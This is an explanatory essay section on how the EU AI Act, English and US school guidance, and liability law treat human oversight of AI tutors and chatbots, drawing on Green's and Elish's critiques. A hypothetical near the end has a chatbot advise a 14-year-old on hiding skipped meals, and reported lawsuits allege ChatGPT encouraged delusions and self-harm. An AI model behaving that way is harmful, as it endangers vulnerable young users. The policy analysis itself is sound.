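Annex III of the EU AI Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The full wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes evaluations "used to steer the learning process". Read literally, that describes any AI tutor that judges an answer and uses that judgment to choose the next question.

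The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret it much more narrowly. Evaluation counts only if it contributes to a grade, a qualification or a similar decision about someone's education. Tutoring systems that give feedback or adjust the difficulty are outside the category. So are chatbots that students use by choice, unless they lead to a recognised credential.

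What matters is therefore what happens to the AI's judgements. The examples below resemble products and trials from earlier sections, as if schools in the EU used them:

| Use | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| An AI tutor gives hints on fractions | Not high-risk |
| A teenager chooses to use ChatGPT for homework | Not high-risk |
| A dashboard score shows a teacher whom to help | Not high-risk |
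| The same score counts towards a student's final grade | High-risk |
| An assistant uses an AI's judgements to mark an essay that counts towards a grade | High-risk |

The third and fourth rows could involve the same software. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives a similar example, a learning assistant that becomes high-risk because teachers use its end-of-unit reports to decide grades. Classification normally depends on the provider's intended purpose. But under Article 25, a school that uses an ordinary AI tutor for a high-risk purpose can take on a provider's legal duties, and few schools could meet them.

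The draft isn't fully consistent. It exempts software that adapts lessons to a student, but its passage on assessing a student's level covers software that determines the most suitable "training module" to take next, much like what many adaptive tutors do. The guidelines are non-binding, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, expected the final version by the end of the year.

The draft is clear that a provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a person to be involved, even if it promises that a teacher will approve every AI-proposed grade. The provider would have to show that the AI does only a minor or preparatory task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given, and that it doesn't profile students.

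The law will therefore require trained oversight of an AI that helps to grade an essay, but not of one that explains photosynthesis to the same student every evening. There is a reasonable case for this, since a wrong grade can lose someone a university place, while most wrong hints do little harm. The case is weaker for a conversation about self-harm, which can matter far more than a grade and which Annex III's education entries don't cover.

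Some lighter duties apply to ordinary AI tutors. Providers must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's "AI literacy", although a 2026 amendment weakened this duty and states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

### December 2027 or August 2028?

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

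The oversight duties apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If a state school counts as a public authority, an exam-marking system that it buys in 2027 and leaves unchanged could run for more than two years before the duties apply to it.

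One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so a future standard on oversight could determine whether they must run tests with planted errors or need only a signed checklist. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to draw on current research into automation bias.

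### School guidance in England and the United States

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. It covers filtering, monitoring, and design and testing, and its latest version, from January 2026, adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Under the monitoring standards, products should alert staff to harmful content and to possible disclosures by students. Suppliers are expected to test their products, but they are not expected to test whether staff respond well to the alerts.

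These standards are guidance, though that may change. In November 2026 ministers announced a government-run certification scheme for educational technology, and companies may be legally required to take part if too few join, according to Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026). Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools. A week later the minister Paul Waugh took a much harder line in reply to a Conservative question, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). He may have meant general-purpose chatbots, since the government had just proposed standards for AI tutors.

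In the United States, the Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023) made "humans in the loop" its first recommendation. It compared good educational AI to an electric bicycle, which the rider steers while the motor reduces the effort, and contrasted it with a robot vacuum cleaner, which works alone. The bicycle comparison fits Tutor CoPilot, whose tutors ask for suggestions when they want them, but not a chatbot that talks to 30 students at once while their teacher watches a dashboard. A July 2025 department letter on federal funding similarly said that AI should support educators, not replace them.

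Washington State's January 2024 school guidance uses the formula "Human → AI → Human", in which a person starts with a question, uses AI, and then reflects on the result. A teacher who plans a lesson this way knows the subject, but when a student asks a chatbot for help, the person reflecting on the result is the student. Li's experiment with a faulty statistics chatbot found that students are poor at noticing a chatbot's errors.

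| Rules | Legal force | Must a person be present? | Evidence that the person catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses in education | Binding from December 2027 | Yes, with training and authority | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, ordinary AI tutors | Lighter duties only | No | No |
| Department for Education standards | Guidance, with certification planned | Yes, to receive alerts | No |
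| US federal report of 2023 | Advice | Yes | No |
| Washington State guidance | Advice | Yes, before and after the AI | No |

### Green's case against oversight policies

"Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the economist Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, developed this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. As a result, he says, the policies leave the algorithms' flaws in place while making it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms.

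Much of the evidence on AI tutors and assistants, including the experiments with planted errors and dangerous commands, supports the first part. But the programmers who checked a coding agent's work caught more of its silent defects after getting feedback, so concluding that people can't supervise AI at all would go too far.

Showing that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is harder, because that requires knowing what a school or government would have done without the policies. The AI Act prevents one form of this legitimising, since having a human approver doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk rules. Certification in England could either discourage bad systems or legitimise them. A certificate that covers alerts but not what happens after them may persuade schools to buy a product whose alerts nobody reads.

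Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The defendant can't choose another algorithm, but a family can usually stop using a chatbot. A student whose school assigns one has less choice. Refusing to approve a poorly supervised AI tutor also has a downside if the student would otherwise have no tutor, or would use an unsupervised chatbot at home.

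### The nearest human

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the reputation of the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame for a failure, even when the operator had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised operators' mistakes more than the systems that had confused them.

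The law can produce a similar result, as a later case shows. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet US safety investigators had also faulted Uber, in part for doing too little about its drivers' tendency to pay less attention as they came to rely on the automation.

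The driver was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given her a job in which attention predictably fades, and it could have changed the job more easily than she could have kept her attention from fading. The same is true of a tutoring company that asks one tutor to approve five or six drafts a minute all afternoon.

### Two replies

The best reason to keep a person involved may be accountability, which doesn't require that person to catch every mistake in advance. A student who gets an unfair grade needs to be able to complain to someone who can understand the problem and change the grade. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. A named person who must answer for a decision also has a reason to take care over it.

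This reply works well for grades, which students can see and dispute. It works less well for tutoring, because a student who has learned something false doesn't know there is anything to appeal. The person who hears appeals also doesn't have to be the one who watches the AI. A school could appoint someone with time to investigate complaints without claiming that they supervise every chat.

The other reply is to accept most of Green's evidence and change what the law requires. A regulator could require a deployer to show, in a test with planted errors, that its supervisors catch a stated share of serious mistakes. Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and support its oversight plan with evidence, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. Nuclear operators and airport screeners are already tested on their own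 performance.

Supervisors' tested performance would be a better basis for the law than their presence, but testing has drawbacks. A village school can't run an audit with hundreds of planted errors, so the provider would have to do most of the testing. A fixed pass mark would also tempt companies to plant easy errors. And if regulators punished individual supervisors for low scores, the test could create the crumple zone that Elish describes. It would be safer to hold the company responsible for the score, since it sets the workload and designs the screen.

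### After one harmful reply

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to skip meals without anyone noticing, and it advises her on how to do it.

| | Could they see the reply? | Could they have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a dashboard | Yes, but only by opening that chat | No, because the student read it at once |
| Parent with a linked account | No | Only by blocking the chatbot in advance |
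| Company that runs the chatbot | Yes, in its records | Yes, through the model, its instructions and its filters |

If the teacher received an alert at two o'clock and ignored it, she shares responsibility for what happened afterwards. If she received none, blaming her for not reading one chat out of 30 would hold her responsible for a failure she had little power to prevent. The school may still be at fault if it chose a product without checking its alerts or gave nobody time to answer them. Employers commonly have to pay for harm caused by an employee's negligence at work, so even a careless teacher might not have to pay for it herself.

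The parent has even less control. A notice from OpenAI gives the type of concern without quoting the child, and it may never arrive. It would be fair to expect a parent to respond sensibly to a warning, but not to catch a reply the company doesn't let them read.

The company had the most control, and in the EU an injured student will soon find it easier to sue. A directive on defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. The student would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Someone else's failure to act doesn't reduce the company's liability, so it would owe her the same amount even if a teacher had missed an alert.

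In the United States, the clearest current test of company responsibility is a set of lawsuits against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They have not yet proved these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

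The central allegation is about what OpenAI told the public, so the states may not need to show that a particular parent or reviewer failed. This puts the focus on the company instead of the nearest human. Under this approach, a company that promises no critical message will go unseen is easier to sue than one that describes its alerts as imperfect, even if the alerts work equally well. Companies could respond by improving their supervision or just by promising less.

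A ruling for the states might not settle who must supervise a chatbot, because the court could find that OpenAI misled people without the court deciding what adequate supervision would be. A settlement could go further, since the states could ask OpenAI to have outsiders regularly test its parental alerts and publish how many cases the alerts miss. None of the school rules in England or the United States now requires this.
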